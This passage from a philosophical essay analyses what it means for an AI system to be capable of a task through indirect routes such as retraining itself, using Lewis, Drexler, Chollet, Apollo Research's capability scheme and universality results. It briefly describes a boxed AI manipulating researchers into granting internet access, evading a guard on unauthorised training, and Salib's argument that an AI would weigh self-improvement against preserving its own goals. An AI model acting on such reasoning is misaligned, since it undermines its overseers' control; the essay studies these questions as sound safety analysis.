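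Lewis's analysis, which was not written about machines that improve themselves, gives different answers for them depending on what we take $x$ to be. Suppose first that $x$ is only the original weights, and excludes the scaffold, the training program and the cluster. Then the weights are like the dead wire. Something external would respond to the request by producing a new set of weights, and nothing about the original weights would be a complete cause of the proof, so the original weights are not disposed to solve the problem.

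Now let $x$ be the whole system, including the training program and the cluster. On Monday this system has the intrinsic property $B$ of containing programs for retraining and weights good enough to write and attempt the practice problems. The request together with $B$ would cause the retraining, which would cause the new weights, which would cause the proof. The new weights don't exist on Monday, just as the cracks in a glass don't exist before the blow, but they would result from what the system already contains. On this reading, the whole system is disposed on Monday to solve the problem.

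The whole system is also disposed to fail, because its present weights would cause a wrong answer if they stayed as they are. Lewis saw that his analysis allows a thing to have opposite dispositions, and he thought this surprising but harmless. His example is a fragile glass with a built-in mechanism that would toughen it as soon as anything struck it. The glass is disposed to break because of its present structure, and disposed not to break because of the mechanism. The two people who disagreed about the mathematician's model may each have had a different one of the system's dispositions in mind.

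The requirement that $x$ keep $B$ matters when the training overwrites the old weights instead of making a copy. If $B$ included the exact values of the old weights, the system could keep $B$ only if no training took place. Lewis noticed similarly that if a blow left the whole intrinsic character of a glass unchanged, the glass wouldn't bend or vibrate, and so wouldn't break. So $B$ has to be looser, such as having weights at least as good at the practice problems as the old ones. The improved weights would normally have that property. But if an early round of training damaged the skills that later rounds rely on, the system would lose $B$ partway through, and this $B$ would no longer show that the system was disposed to succeed.

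Outside help makes the verdict less certain. If the system rents its computers, we might treat them like the oxygen around a match, which the match needs but doesn't contain, because an $x$-complete cause may leave out events outside $x$. An engineer who chooses the practice problems and corrects the training program whenever it fails seems closer to the electro-fink. Lewis's definition gives no boundary between these two kinds of help. A reasonable guide is how specific the help is to the task. Rented computers would serve almost any project equally well, whereas the engineer contributes part of the solution.

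Lewis insists that a thing's dispositions depend on its intrinsic properties. In his example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a big brother who is strong and willing to fight. Lewis says that the disposition protecting Willie belongs to the brother. By the same reasoning, if a weak model forwards every hard problem to a strong one, the ability belongs to the strong one. This seems the right way to assign credit, but anyone predicting what will happen when the weak model is given a hard problem still needs to know about the strong one.

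Hájek rejects the assumption that dispositions are intrinsic. He argues that a match in his kitchen is disposed to light, while an exact duplicate in a vacuum is not. He also disagrees about the dead wire, arguing that in its surroundings it is disposed to conduct when touched, even though it isn't live, because the machine can change it. There may be other wires that the machine can't change. Hájek suggests either including the environment in the description of the stimulus or ascribing the disposition to the thing and its environment together.

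For AI systems, this separates the question of whether a model is competent at a task now from that of what would happen if somebody set it to work in a particular environment. Two models may both fail today even though a week of retraining would help only one. Hájek's approach is more useful to a tester than Lewis's because the tester can investigate both questions without first deciding what is intrinsic to the system.

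Two further objections affect how such a claim should be worded. The first concerns chance. Hájek denies that a glass with a 90% chance of breaking when struck *would* break if struck, since it might survive, yet the glass is plainly fragile. He thinks ordinary cases like this refute both the simple analysis and Lewis's repaired one. Retraining also involves chance, so a claim about what it would achieve should include a probability. The second objection concerns *masks*, which block a response without removing its basis, as an antidote does with a poison. *Lewis’ conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* argues that Lewis's repair fails to deal with them. A guard program that shuts down unauthorised training runs would be a mask. Lewis's answer was to describe the stimulus more carefully, so that a poison kills if someone takes it without its antidote. Similarly, the claim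 about the AI would be that it would solve the problem if nothing stopped the training.

Whether an indirect route matters may also depend on the word we use. Lewis retold a story, which he more or less credited to the philosopher Daniel Nolan, about a man who hates styrofoam so much that whenever he hears someone strike a styrofoam dish, he comes and tears it apart. Dishes near him therefore tend to end up broken if struck, but Lewis thought that calling them fragile would be misleading at best, because the word suggests a direct and standard way of breaking. "Lethal" has no such suggestion. Everyone calls HIV a lethal virus, although in Lewis's slightly simplified account it kills by disabling the body's defences so that other pathogens can kill the patient. Words for abilities differ in the same way. Nobody would call a system fluent in Finnish because it sends every sentence to a translation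 service, but a system that would break into a network by first building the tools it needs is still a threat to that network.

### Learning and competence

Lewis and Aristotle both treat learning as how one goes from lacking an ability to having it. Systems can also be good or bad at learning. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, complains that the usual definitions of superintelligence, including Good's and Bostrom's, confuse the ability to learn with *competence*, the ability to perform. People call a child intelligent because of how well the child learns, and an expert intelligent because of what the expert can do. The two are hard to separate in humans, who learn as they work. Even so, if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise intelligence in the scientist's solutions.

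Drexler writes that separating learning from performing is standard practice in AI. Each released version of a system can be fixed software that performs without learning, and another system can download its knowledge instead of studying. The mathematician's model fits this description, since its weights are the same after a thousand attempts as before.

Drexler also argues that the ability to learn is just another capability. Developing a capability means building a system that provides it, and the builder need not change in the process. Similarly, a running coach who has never run a mile in under four minutes may be very good at producing athletes who do. We don't say that the coach can run that fast, because coaching is a different ability, which the coach already has.

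The same description fits the mathematician's system. On Monday it had little or no direct ability to solve the problem, but it turned out to have a direct ability to carry out a training project that produces a solver. When a system reaches one goal indirectly, it is therefore using another ability directly. A tester can measure that ability in the ordinary way, by giving the system several such projects and counting how many produce a copy that succeeds.

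Drexler doubted that self-modification would be the normal way for systems to improve. He expected better results from pooling data from many copies and having a central development service build, test and distribute upgrades. If he is right, the power to acquire new abilities will often belong to the service rather than to the individual copies it upgrades. A copy that someone else obtained would then keep its competence but be much less likely to improve.

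In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, also published in 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill over a range of tasks. He argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of a system's intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. Under his definition, a system rates higher if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, and if its tasks differ more from those it has already met.

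Suppose that two models both fail the mathematician's problem on Monday and that retrained copies of both solve it on Sunday. One needed five thousand practice problems and the other needed five million. On Chollet's definition, the first learned far more efficiently, other things being equal. It would also be more likely to solve a new problem by a Wednesday deadline. Saying only that both models could acquire the ability would leave out this difference. Chollet's definition takes into account the knowledge and experience needed to acquire a skill, and anyone with a deadline or a budget also has to consider time and computing power.

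### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, proposed a scheme that distinguishes three kinds of capability. Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues explain in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* that the scheme depends on a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities for acting that its surroundings give it, such as internet access.

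*Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now with the affordances it has. *Reachable capabilities* also include what it could do with affordances it could eventually obtain from its present position. *Absolute capabilities* are what it could do given any hypothetical affordances, whether or not it can get them.

For a trained chatbot whose files are in cold storage, chatting is an absolute capability, but it is neither contextual nor reachable because the chatbot has no way to load itself. Sharkey and colleagues give adding two six-digit numbers as an example of a reachable capability. A model such as GPT-4 might be unable to do this unaided, but if it can browse the web, it can find a calculator online.

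The stored chatbot, like Aristotle's sleeping scholar of grammar, has the skill but can't use it until someone else acts. The mathematician's model, by contrast, lacks the skill but has a way of getting it. A system can therefore have an ability without having it within reach, and vice versa.

Retraining is harder to place in the scheme:

| Task | Contextual? | Reachable? | Absolute? |
|---|---|---|---|
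| Chatting, for a model in cold storage | No | No | Yes |
| Browsing the web, without internet access | No | Only if the system can obtain access | Yes |
| Adding six-digit numbers, with a web browser | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solving the mathematician's problem by retraining | No | Yes, it seems | Unclear |

The last entry is unclear because two claims by Sharkey and colleagues conflict when a system can rewrite its own weights. The first is that affordances determine which of a system's absolute capabilities it can reach, so any capability it can reach must already be an absolute one. The second is that training changes absolute capabilities but new affordances do not. Access to a computing cluster and to its own weights is an affordance, yet it lets the system train itself and so change its absolute capabilities.

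If we count the solution among the first model's absolute capabilities because some hypothetical set of affordances would lead to it, then those capabilities already include whatever the system could ever train itself to do, and self-training can't increase them. If we instead tie absolute capabilities to the present weights, the solution is not among them, so it can't be reachable either, even though the system does reach it within a week using what it has.

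The conflict also arises without retraining. Sharkey and colleagues count prompts and stored databases as parts of a system, and they note that adding a few worked examples to a language model's prompt may enable it to succeed at a task it had failed. On their account, this changes the system's absolute capabilities even though the weights stay the same. A system with a scaffold that lets the model save notes for later use can therefore make small changes to its own absolute capabilities when the notes help.

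One way to mend the scheme is to keep track of the system's state separately from its affordances. Let $\sigma$ be the state, meaning the weights, prompts and stored notes, let $a$ be the available affordances, and let $C(\sigma, a)$ be the set of things the system can do straight away. Then

$$\text{contextual} = C(\sigma, a), \qquad \text{absolute} = \bigcup_{\text{all } a'} C(\sigma, a'), \qquad \text{reachable} = \bigcup_{(\sigma', a')} C(\sigma', a'),$$

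where the last union covers every combination of state and affordances that the system could get to from $(\sigma, a)$ by its own steps, including the present one. If those steps can change only the affordances, everything reachable is also absolute, as in the original scheme. If they can also change the state, some reachable capabilities may lie outside the absolute ones. The solution to the mathematician's problem is one of these. A system's *acquirable abilities*, the ones it lacks now but could gain by steps open to it, are those that are reachable but not contextual.

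Most of Sharkey and colleagues' practical advice still applies after this change. They recommend auditing a system before expanding its affordances, and they give unrestricted control of a supercomputing cluster as an example of an excessive affordance. They also describe a system that can only interact with the world by exchanging text with researchers through a terminal. If it were capable enough, it might manipulate them into giving it internet access, so its reachable capabilities could be dangerous even while its contextual ones remained small. The mended scheme adds that an auditor can't establish an upper limit on such a system's capabilities by testing its present weights with every available tool, because with access to its weights it might be able to train itself beyond that limit.

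The word "eventually" in the definition of reachable capabilities creates a different problem, which the notation does not solve. The definition sets no deadline, so a task counts as reachable whether the system would need a minute to find a calculator or a century to complete a training run.

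## The argument for counting indirect routes, and the limits it needs

A bank that asks whether a gang can open its vault doesn't care whether the gang already owns the right drill or would have to steal one first. A similar thought lies behind the worry about AI systems that can improve themselves. As an argument, it has four steps:

1. What makes a system a threat is the outcome it would bring about, whatever the route.
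2. A system is capable of an outcome if it would bring that outcome about by taking steps that are open to it.
3. Improving itself is a step open to some systems.
4. Therefore, a system that can improve itself enough is capable of whatever the improved system can do.

The numbering is a reconstruction, but Bostrom's claims about indirect reach rest on something like these premises. The reply that an AI lacking some skill could acquire it rests on them too.

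The first premise suits questions about threats, but someone who wants to know what a set of weights contains has good reason to reject it. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities from one language model to another, counts a capability as present if the model's average score over a range of questions and prompts stays well above a baseline and is stable under small changes of wording. The paper separates *latent* capabilities, which a better prompt can bring out, from *absent* ones, which the model can acquire only through explicit training. By this standard, the mathematician's model lacks the ability on Monday, whatever happens by Sunday. This is a reasonable way to describe the weights, but it isn't enough to judge whether the bank's vault is safe.

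Even for threats, the first premise is slightly too strong. A gang that has to steal a drill might get caught stealing it. Indirect routes take time and leave traces, so two systems that would reach the same outcome may not be equally dangerous.

The second premise applies the act-conditional analysis to a series of actions instead of a single one. The argument depends mostly on this premise, and the best support for it comes from what happens inside a computer.

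### One long computation

Imagine a sealed box that contains a computer, a model's weights, a scaffold, a training program and a proof checker. A question goes in. After that nothing else enters, and a week later an answer comes out. Let $s_0$ be the entire contents of the computer's memory just after the question arrives, including the file of weights, and let $f$ be the fixed rule by which the hardware turns the contents at one moment into the contents at the next. Then

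$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t),$$

and the answer is part of some later state $s_n$. Random choices don't spoil this picture, because a program can generate them from a number stored in $s_0$.

Suppose there are three such boxes. In the first, the model spends the week reasoning and writing notes. In the second, it writes a search program and runs it. In the third, it retrains a copy of itself, and the copy answers. The rule $f$ is the same in all three, and only the contents of memory change, which include new weights as well as notes. Someone who accepts that the first box could answer the question within a week therefore has no obvious reason to deny that the third could.

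Results about universal computation make it hard to separate thinking from self-improvement on the grounds that thinking uses a model's weights and self-improvement changes them. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that follows a finite table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other, given a description of that machine on its tape. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, showed that the language model Flan-U-PaLM 540B can run a universal Turing machine once it has an external memory to read and write, with no change to its weights. Without such a memory, a deterministic model that reads only a bounded length of text is no more powerful than a machine with a fixed number of internal states.

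*Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) does without the external memory and relies on the model's own output, which can grow without limit. The paper translates a universal machine into 2,027 rules over an alphabet of 262 symbols, then gives a single system prompt that makes Google's gemini-1.5-pro-001 apply every rule correctly.

Training a network is also a computation, so a model with fixed weights could in principle write out, as text, every arithmetic step of training a successor and then running it. The text would contain a complete act of self-improvement, though an observer would see only a model thinking for an extremely long time. Schuurmans doesn't draw this conclusion, but it follows from the universality result.

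The two ends differ even though no sharp line separates them. A retrained copy still exists when the week is over and may solve the next problem in minutes, whereas a week's notes on one problem may be useless for another. The continuity argument supports only the claim that if a week of thinking counts as a way of being able to answer, then a week of self-improvement inside the box should count too. That claim applies to the box as a whole, while the original weights by themselves are still like the dead wire.

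The argument applies only while the box is sealed, so that its answer depends on $s_0$ alone. Suppose the question is which of a million combinations opens a safe, and $s_0$ contains no information about it. The box will give the same answer whichever combination is correct, so it will be right in one case out of a million, however much it improves itself first. The same limit applies to a password, or to the result of an experiment that no known theory predicts. A system that needs such data has to get them from outside the box.

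Extra hardware also crosses the boundary. A machine with fixed memory has only finitely many states, so some computations will not fit in it. The universality results assume memory that can grow without limit. If the system rents a second cluster halfway through the week, the work is still one long computation, but it belongs to a larger system than the one that received the question. Human help also crosses the boundary, and it brings in judgement as well as information.

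The mathematician's case closely resembles the sealed box. Once the mathematician has connected the cluster, the weights, the checker and the training program are inside, and no hints arrive from outside. The continuity argument therefore covers the system from Monday morning onwards, but not the model alone on Sunday evening, when it had no permission to retrain and the cluster was still outside help.

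### If everyone can do everything

The objection that threatens the whole argument is that it makes ability trivial. A person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computation, one step at a time. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5*, citing a note in Bostrom's chapter, observes that people can therefore solve every computable problem, though very slowly. Nearly everyone has access to pencil and paper, so by the second premise nearly everyone is capable of working out whatever the most powerful AI will ever work out.

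Another version starts from Bostrom's claim that present-day humans have the same indirect reach as the superintelligence they may one day build. If indirect reach is enough to count as capable, every human community already counts as capable of whatever a superintelligence could do.

Language models are reclassified as capable in the same way. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (2026) argues that if a computer can perform an ability such as reasoning, any universal Turing machine can perform it too. Because trained language models are universal computers, the paper concludes that their failures in tests don't show any inherent computational limitation. By this reasoning, a chatbot from 2024 would be capable of anything that any later system can compute. The word "capable" would then apply to all of a company's models, so it wouldn't help the company decide which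 ones to guard.

The physicist David Deutsch accepts much of what this objection treats as absurd. Deutsch (2019) argued in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains can think anything that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) can. He reasoned that all thinking is computation, and that any computer with a universal set of elementary operations can emulate any other. Brains and AGIs could therefore differ only in speed and memory, and technology can equalise both. He concluded that people needn't fear becoming to AGIs what insects are to people.

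Deutsch calls humans *universal explainers*, meaning that they can explain anything that can be explained. *David Deutsch on universal explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes a passage from his book *The Beginning of Infinity* in which he answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees. Rees had speculated that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, we can compensate with computers, as people have long done with pencil and paper. If no such aid would be enough, he argues, then Rees is claiming that part of the world is inexplicable, which amounts to an appeal to the supernatural.

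The second half of this reply is weaker than the first. An explanation might exist, and some mind might grasp it, even if not every universal computer could arrive at it. Universality guarantees that a machine can run the right program once it has one, but doesn't supply that program. Deutsch himself treats universal explanation as more than universal computation. He expects AI to reach it in a single jump, and in his 2019 essay he denies that the AI systems of the time could think in this sense. So his view doesn't support calling a language model capable of everything merely because it can imitate a Turing machine.

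Deutsch's examples show what he means by "can". In the interview *David Deutsch*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether someone who can't total a bank deposit slip could create the theory of quantum computing "if he wanted to". Deutsch answered that hardware isn't the obstacle, except in cases of serious brain damage. But he added that wanting to learn isn't enough, because the person's existing "software" must be conceptually ready. He compared this to the case of Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin. Nothing about Hall's hardware or software prevents him from learning it, but he will never want it enough to go through the process.

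This is close to the sense in which Lewis could speak Finnish. It describes what a mind could do when we hold very few facts fixed and set no time limit. Deutsch recognises the drawback of setting no limit. He told Patel that there are many instances of the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) that people couldn't solve in the age of the universe.

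### Finding an answer and affording it

One reply to the triviality objection is that carrying out a procedure differs from finding it. Someone who can work through a program with a pencil doesn't yet have the ability if somebody else has to provide the program. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* imagines giving a monkey a ridiculously fast universal computer. The monkey may know that it wants unlimited bananas but has no idea how to use the machine to get them. Another commenter grants that most people could run a Turing machine if someone told them how, but doubts that they could arrange it unaided. Moore's agent in front of the safe is in the same position.

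This reply removes many but not all of the absurd cases, because some procedures include the search for a solution. For example, anybody can learn to write down every possible string of symbols, shortest first, check whether each is a valid proof of the theorem, and stop when one is. This procedure will find a proof if one exists, so a person who knows that one exists also knows that the procedure will work, and meets Moore's condition. It would still be absurd to say that the person can prove the theorem this way, because the search would never finish in practice.

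In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, Aaronson (2011) argues that philosophers have paid too much attention to which problems a machine can solve in principle and too little to how much computation the solutions take. One of his examples closely resembles the mathematician's problem. In a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel considered the task of deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most $n$ symbols. A computer can always do it by checking all $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary symbols. For $n = 1000$, that is about $10^{301}$ strings. A machine that checked a billion billion strings every second would need about $10^{283}$ seconds, and the universe is only about $4 \times 10^{17}$ seconds old. Aaronson writes that we have to treat differences this vast as differences in kind, like the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading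 every possible book of that length.

The person with the pencil would also need a very long time. A model with ten billion weights performs roughly twenty billion additions and multiplications to produce one fragment of text. At ten seconds each, with no sleep, a person would need more than six thousand years per fragment. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* thinks people are too inaccurate to simulate a Turing machine at all, and another replies that the computation could be arranged to tolerate an error rate of, say, 5%. The second commenter seems right in principle, but the necessary repetition would take even longer.

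So universality means that a solution is somewhere within a machine's range, but it doesn't establish how much work it takes to find. The triviality objection succeeds against the second premise as it stands because that premise puts no limit on the number of steps. With a limit, a person with a pencil and a model with a computing cluster no longer have the same abilities.

Some indirect routes may be quick enough to use. Gödel also pointed out in his letter that nobody knew how to rule out a far quicker method of finding proofs. This became the question of whether P equals NP, meaning whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. According to Aaronson, nearly all specialists assume the answer is no. But P and NP concern how solving time grows over whole classes of problems. The mathematician needs to solve only one problem, and a quick method may exist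 for it even if none works for all of them.

Self-improvement matters here because it can change the method as well as the speed. Doubling a machine's speed halves the time for every task. A better method, as another commenter on *Superintelligence 5* notes, can make the time for certain tasks drop abruptly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, give a simple calculation that shows how. They study a kind of training that, like the mathematician's, relies on a program to check the model's answers. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and the model gets each step right with probability 0.3, independently of the others. It then gets all five right with probability

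$$0.3^5 \approx 0.0024.$$

Wang and colleagues call this the Multiplicative Barrier. If training raises the probability of success on a single step to 0.7, the probability for the whole problem becomes $0.7^5 \approx 0.168$, and the average number of attempts per success falls from about 410 to 6. With ten steps, it would fall from about 170,000 to 35. These numbers are only illustrative, since the steps of a real proof are unlikely to be fully independent, but a moderate gain at each step can bring a problem from far beyond the budget to comfortably within it.

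### Why "can" does not chain

Adding a limit exposes another gap in the argument. Even if the first system can produce an improved one, and the improved one can do the task, it does not necessarily follow that the first system can do the task.

The argument can fail because the stages share a budget. Suppose retraining takes six days and the retrained copy then needs three days to find the proof. The system can produce the copy within a week, and the copy can find the proof within a week, but the two stages together take nine days, so the system can't deliver the proof within a week.

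It can also fail because uncertainty accumulates. Suppose the system has a probability of 0.8 of writing practice problems that are any use. If it does, there is a probability of 0.7 that training on them produces a good enough copy. If that happens too, there is a probability of 0.6 that the copy finds the proof in the time left. The probability of getting the proof is

$$0.8 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.336,$$

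or about 34%. Each stage is more likely than not to succeed once the earlier ones have, yet the whole project fails about two times in three. This calculation doesn't assume that the stages are independent, because the second and third figures are already conditional on earlier success. If "can" means "would succeed more often than not", the system can take each step when it comes to it but can't reach the end. Long chains are worse. Even at 90% per stage, the seventh stage brings the total below half.

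How much second attempts help depends on whether the system can tell which stage went wrong. Suppose the system notices every failed stage and can repeat that stage once, with the same chance of success as before. The stages then succeed with probabilities of 0.96, 0.91 and 0.84, and the whole project succeeds about 73% of the time. If the system can check only the final proof, it has to restart the whole project after a failure, and the chance of success over two complete runs is about 56%. The mathematician's checker can verify a proof, but there may be no comparable way to recognise useful practice problems. Both figures assume that there is time for the repeats and that the cause of the first failure doesn't also cause a second.

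Counting "whatever the improved system can do" also calls for caution because an improved copy may lose an ability that the original had and that a later stage might need. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of loss as *capability erosion*, in which training that raises a model's average score lowers its success on particular problems.

### A bounded claim

These difficulties all come from leaving something out of the claim, and a claim with more places to fill in avoids them. The form below is a synthesis of the points above, and none of the works named here states it:

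> System $S$ can achieve $G$, by permitted changes $C$, within resources $R$ and time $T$, with help $H$, at reliability $p$.

More exactly, the claim is true if and only if there is a plan that $S$ is in a position to adopt, which uses no changes outside $C$ and no help outside $H$, such that

$$\Pr(G \text{ within } R \text{ and } T \mid S \text{ starts the plan}) \ge p.$$

The permitted changes $C$ might include writing tools and keeping notes but exclude altering the weights. If $C$ is empty, the claim is about direct ability. $R$ covers computing power and money, and $H$ covers whatever other people or outside sources supply. The continuity argument does not extend to this outside help. Together, $R$, $T$ and $H$ are the claim's *resource bound*. The words "in a position to adopt" keep a weaker form of Moore's requirement, since the system need only know that a plan is promising, and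 $p$ measures how promising the plan really is.

In this form, abilities do chain. Suppose that $S$ can produce an improved system within resources $R_1$ and time $T_1$ at reliability $p_1$, and that the improved system, starting from what is then in place, would achieve $G$ within $R_2$ and $T_2$ at reliability $p_2$. Then $S$ can achieve $G$ within $R_1 + R_2$ and $T_1 + T_2$ at reliability $p_1 \times p_2$. This is the fourth step of the argument with resources, time and reliability made explicit.

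If a system can solve a problem under tight limits, it can also solve it under looser ones, because the same plan is still available. It follows that a system that can't solve a problem under loose limits can't solve it under tighter ones either. But a tester who has shown only that a system fails under tight limits can't infer whether it would fail under looser ones.

A deadline also makes negative claims testable. Deutsch wrote in his essay that there is no way of proving from an AGI's initial state what it won't eventually think, short of running it. If he is right, nobody could prove in advance that such a system will never solve a given problem. But testers could at least gather evidence for the claim that it can't solve the problem within a week, by letting it try for that long.

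Even a definition that looks absolute usually contains a bound. Wang and colleagues hold that a model fundamentally lacks a capability if it fails despite exhaustive sampling. In practice, they look for 128 failures in a row, which would be unlikely if the success rate were above about 2.3%. They count a problem as feasible if the success rate is at least 12.5%, an average of one success in eight attempts. Their five-step problem has a success rate of 0.0024, so the model would probably fail all 128 attempts, but in a thousand attempts it would succeed at least once about 91% of the time. With a checker to pick out the correct answer, the same weights would lack the capability at 128 attempts and have it at a thousand, although only $R$ has changed.

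The mathematician's system also gets different verdicts under different bounds. In both columns below, $G$ is the existence of a correct proof by the deadline:

| | Tight bound | Loose bound |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted changes $C$ | None | Retraining copies, writing tools |
| Resources $R$ | 100 more attempts | The cluster |
| Time $T$ | Until Monday night | Until Sunday night |
| Help $H$ | The checker | The checker, but no hints |
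| Reliability $p$ | 50% | 50% |
| Verdict | Very probably false | Not settled by one success |

Under the tight bound, a hundred more attempts would produce a proof only about 26% of the time even if each attempt had a 0.3% chance of success, and the thousand failures make a rate that high unlikely. The tester who reported that the model could not solve the problem was making this kind of claim.

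Under the loose bound, the proof on the seventh day shows that the plan could work. It doesn't show that the plan would work half the time, since a plan with a 34% chance of success could also have produced the proof. If the stage probabilities given earlier were accurate and there was no time to repeat a stage, the claim would be false if the required reliability was 50% and true if it was 30%. With time to repeat each stage once, and a system that could tell when a stage had failed, the claim would also be true at 50%. Repeating the project on similar problems would give a better estimate of how often the plan works.

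Neither verdict depends on whether the retrained copy is the same system as the original, because $G$ requires only that a proof exist. Both are about what would happen if the system started on the plan, whether or not it would want to.

How high to set $p$ depends on who is asking. A mathematician who has to pay for the cluster might not think a 34% chance of a proof is worth the money. The owner of a computer network would take a 34% chance of a break-in seriously, and probably a 3% chance too.

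## Whether the improved system is the same one, and whether the first would want it

A mathematician who only needs a correct proof by Sunday doesn't have to care which set of weights writes it. But "it could solve the problem if it wanted to" also suggests that the system that wants to solve the problem is the one that gains the ability, and that wanting to would be enough to start the plan. Either assumption can be false when the plan is to produce a better system.

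### Where a model ends

Harding and Sharadin define ability as reliable success at attempts, so they first have to say what has the ability. A language model could be taken to include the program that splits text into fragments, the one that picks the next fragment, or a filter that blocks harmful answers. They count a feature as part of the model to the extent that it stays fixed across all evaluations. This leaves only the weights and the architecture, because testers vary the prompt, the way of picking fragments and sometimes the way of splitting text. The chips don't count, because people rarely make claims about what a model can do on one particular set of chips.

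Harding and Sharadin count a fine-tuned copy as a second model because they see no difference in kind between fine-tuning an old model and training a new one that starts from the old weights. On this view, the original model lacks any ability that only the fine-tuned copy has. But they add that when a task needs very little fine-tuning compared with the original training, this is indirect evidence that the original model could already do it.

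They consider the choice largely a matter of convention, and recommend whichever convention is most useful for evaluating models. Their convention suits a tester who has to report on one set of weights, but it works less well for a system that keeps changing.

### Samuel and his program

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described a program that learned to play checkers, or draughts. Arthur Samuel worked at IBM. His program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it could reach by adding up features of the board, each multiplied by a coefficient:

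$$\text{score} = c_1 f_1 + c_2 f_2 + \dots + c_n f_n.$$

The program played against itself to find good coefficients. Version A adjusted its coefficients after every move, while version B kept the same ones for the whole game. If A won, B took over A's coefficients; otherwise, the program altered A and tried again. The program lost to Samuel at first but eventually beat him.

That was a modest standard. The book *Artificial Intelligence* describes Samuel as a below-average player who consulted experts but found their skill hard to build into the program. Good amateurs called the program "tricky but beatable". According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, the work still gave people the false impression that checkers was solved.

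Even so, the program came to play better than Samuel, who wrote it. Samuel did not become able to play that well in the ordinary sense, because away from the computer he still had to choose his own moves. But if a tournament had let players consult a computer, he could have played as well as his program, and so could anyone else with access to it. Harding and Sharadin likewise distinguish what a model can do from what someone can do by using it. For example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware itself.

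We naturally say that the program began by losing and ended by winning, which treats it as one program throughout. If new coefficients always made a new model, version A would have become a new model after every move, and no single model would have played a whole game. Harding and Sharadin didn't have to deal with this case because they were writing about language models, whose weights don't change while they answer, but their rule can handle it. In every test of version A, the learning routine stays fixed while the coefficients change, so the routine is part of what is being tested and the coefficients are only its current state. By the same reasoning, a tester who always gave the mathematician's model a training program and a week on the cluster would be testing more than its weights.

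If we decide that the retrained copy is the same system as the original, we can say that the system became able to solve the problem. It doesn't follow that the system could already have solved it on Monday morning, because it may have lacked the ability then, like Aristotle's untaught person.

We could also mean the project or organisation that runs the system. Samuel's project outlasted any one version of his program. According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel*, he went on working on checkers until better play outclassed it. The verdict in both cases depends on what "it" refers to:

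| What "it" refers to | Samuel's checkers | The mathematician's problem |
|---|---|---|
| The first coefficients or weights | Lost to Samuel | Failed a thousand times |
| The system, including its means of changing them | Came to beat Samuel | Produced a proof by Sunday |
| The person or organisation running the system | Could field a program that beat Samuel | Could get a proof this way, and perhaps in other ways |

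An organisation usually has the most options, since it can try a different model or hire an expert if retraining fails. But a larger unit isn't always more capable. Harding and Sharadin imagine a filter that blocks every harmful answer of a certain kind. The model can produce such answers alone, but not with the filter. A thief who copied only the weights wouldn't have the filter, but might also lack the training program and the cluster.

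### Why a system might not want a better successor

A system choosing a plan may have little reason to care whether its successor counts as the same system. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that an agent that is part of its environment has to reason about itself as just another physical system. It then has to predict its future version's behaviour as it would any other system's.

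Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) observe in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* that an agent with versatile enough ways of acting could in principle change its own source code. They ask whether it would want to. The usual answer is yes, because greater capability helps with almost any goal.

The law professor Peter Salib disagrees. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), he argues that an improved AI threatens the original for the same reasons that a very capable AI threatens people. He uses words such as "want" and "fear" as metaphors, and his argument requires only that systems act as if they had goals.

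Suppose an AI that makes paper clips, AI1, could build a more capable successor, AI2. If AI2's goal is to collect steel, it might dismantle the computers that AI1 runs on. Copying AI1's goal into AI2 doesn't solve the problem if AI1 gets credit only for the clips it makes itself, because AI2 would then get credit only for the clips AI2 makes and would compete with AI1.

AI1 could instead arrange for AI2 to share its reward. But a system may learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests that each needed a key. During training there were always more chests than keys. When the researchers supplied twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless. Similarly,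 AI1 might have come to value bending metal, while AI2 might discover that casting is faster and come to value that. AI2 would make more paper clips, but AI1 would consider the result a failure.

AI1 can't simply copy its learned goals either, because they are spread across billions of weights in a form AI1 would first have to learn to read. Salib sets aside whether AI2 would be the same AI as AI1. If AI1's goals would not survive the change, then AI1, judging by its present goals, should neither create AI2 nor become it.

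Ordinary fine-tuning gives this worry some support, because even modest retraining can change what a model tries to do. Harding and Sharadin argue that training models to refuse harmful requests leaves most of their abilities intact but makes them much less likely to attempt harmful tasks. This training changes the weights far less than the training before it.

### Which ability arrives first

Salib's conclusion depends on when an AI acquires three capabilities: improving itself, recognising the risk in doing so, and aligning the result, which here means ensuring that the successor keeps the original's goals. An AI that doesn't recognise the risk has no reason to hold back, and one that can align its successor can go ahead safely. The order of arrival therefore determines what the AI does. The last column gives Salib's initial estimate of the danger to people:

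| Order of arrival | What the AI does | Danger |
|---|---|---|
| Improving, recognising, aligning | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses | Moderate |
| Improving, aligning, recognising | Improves without pausing | High |
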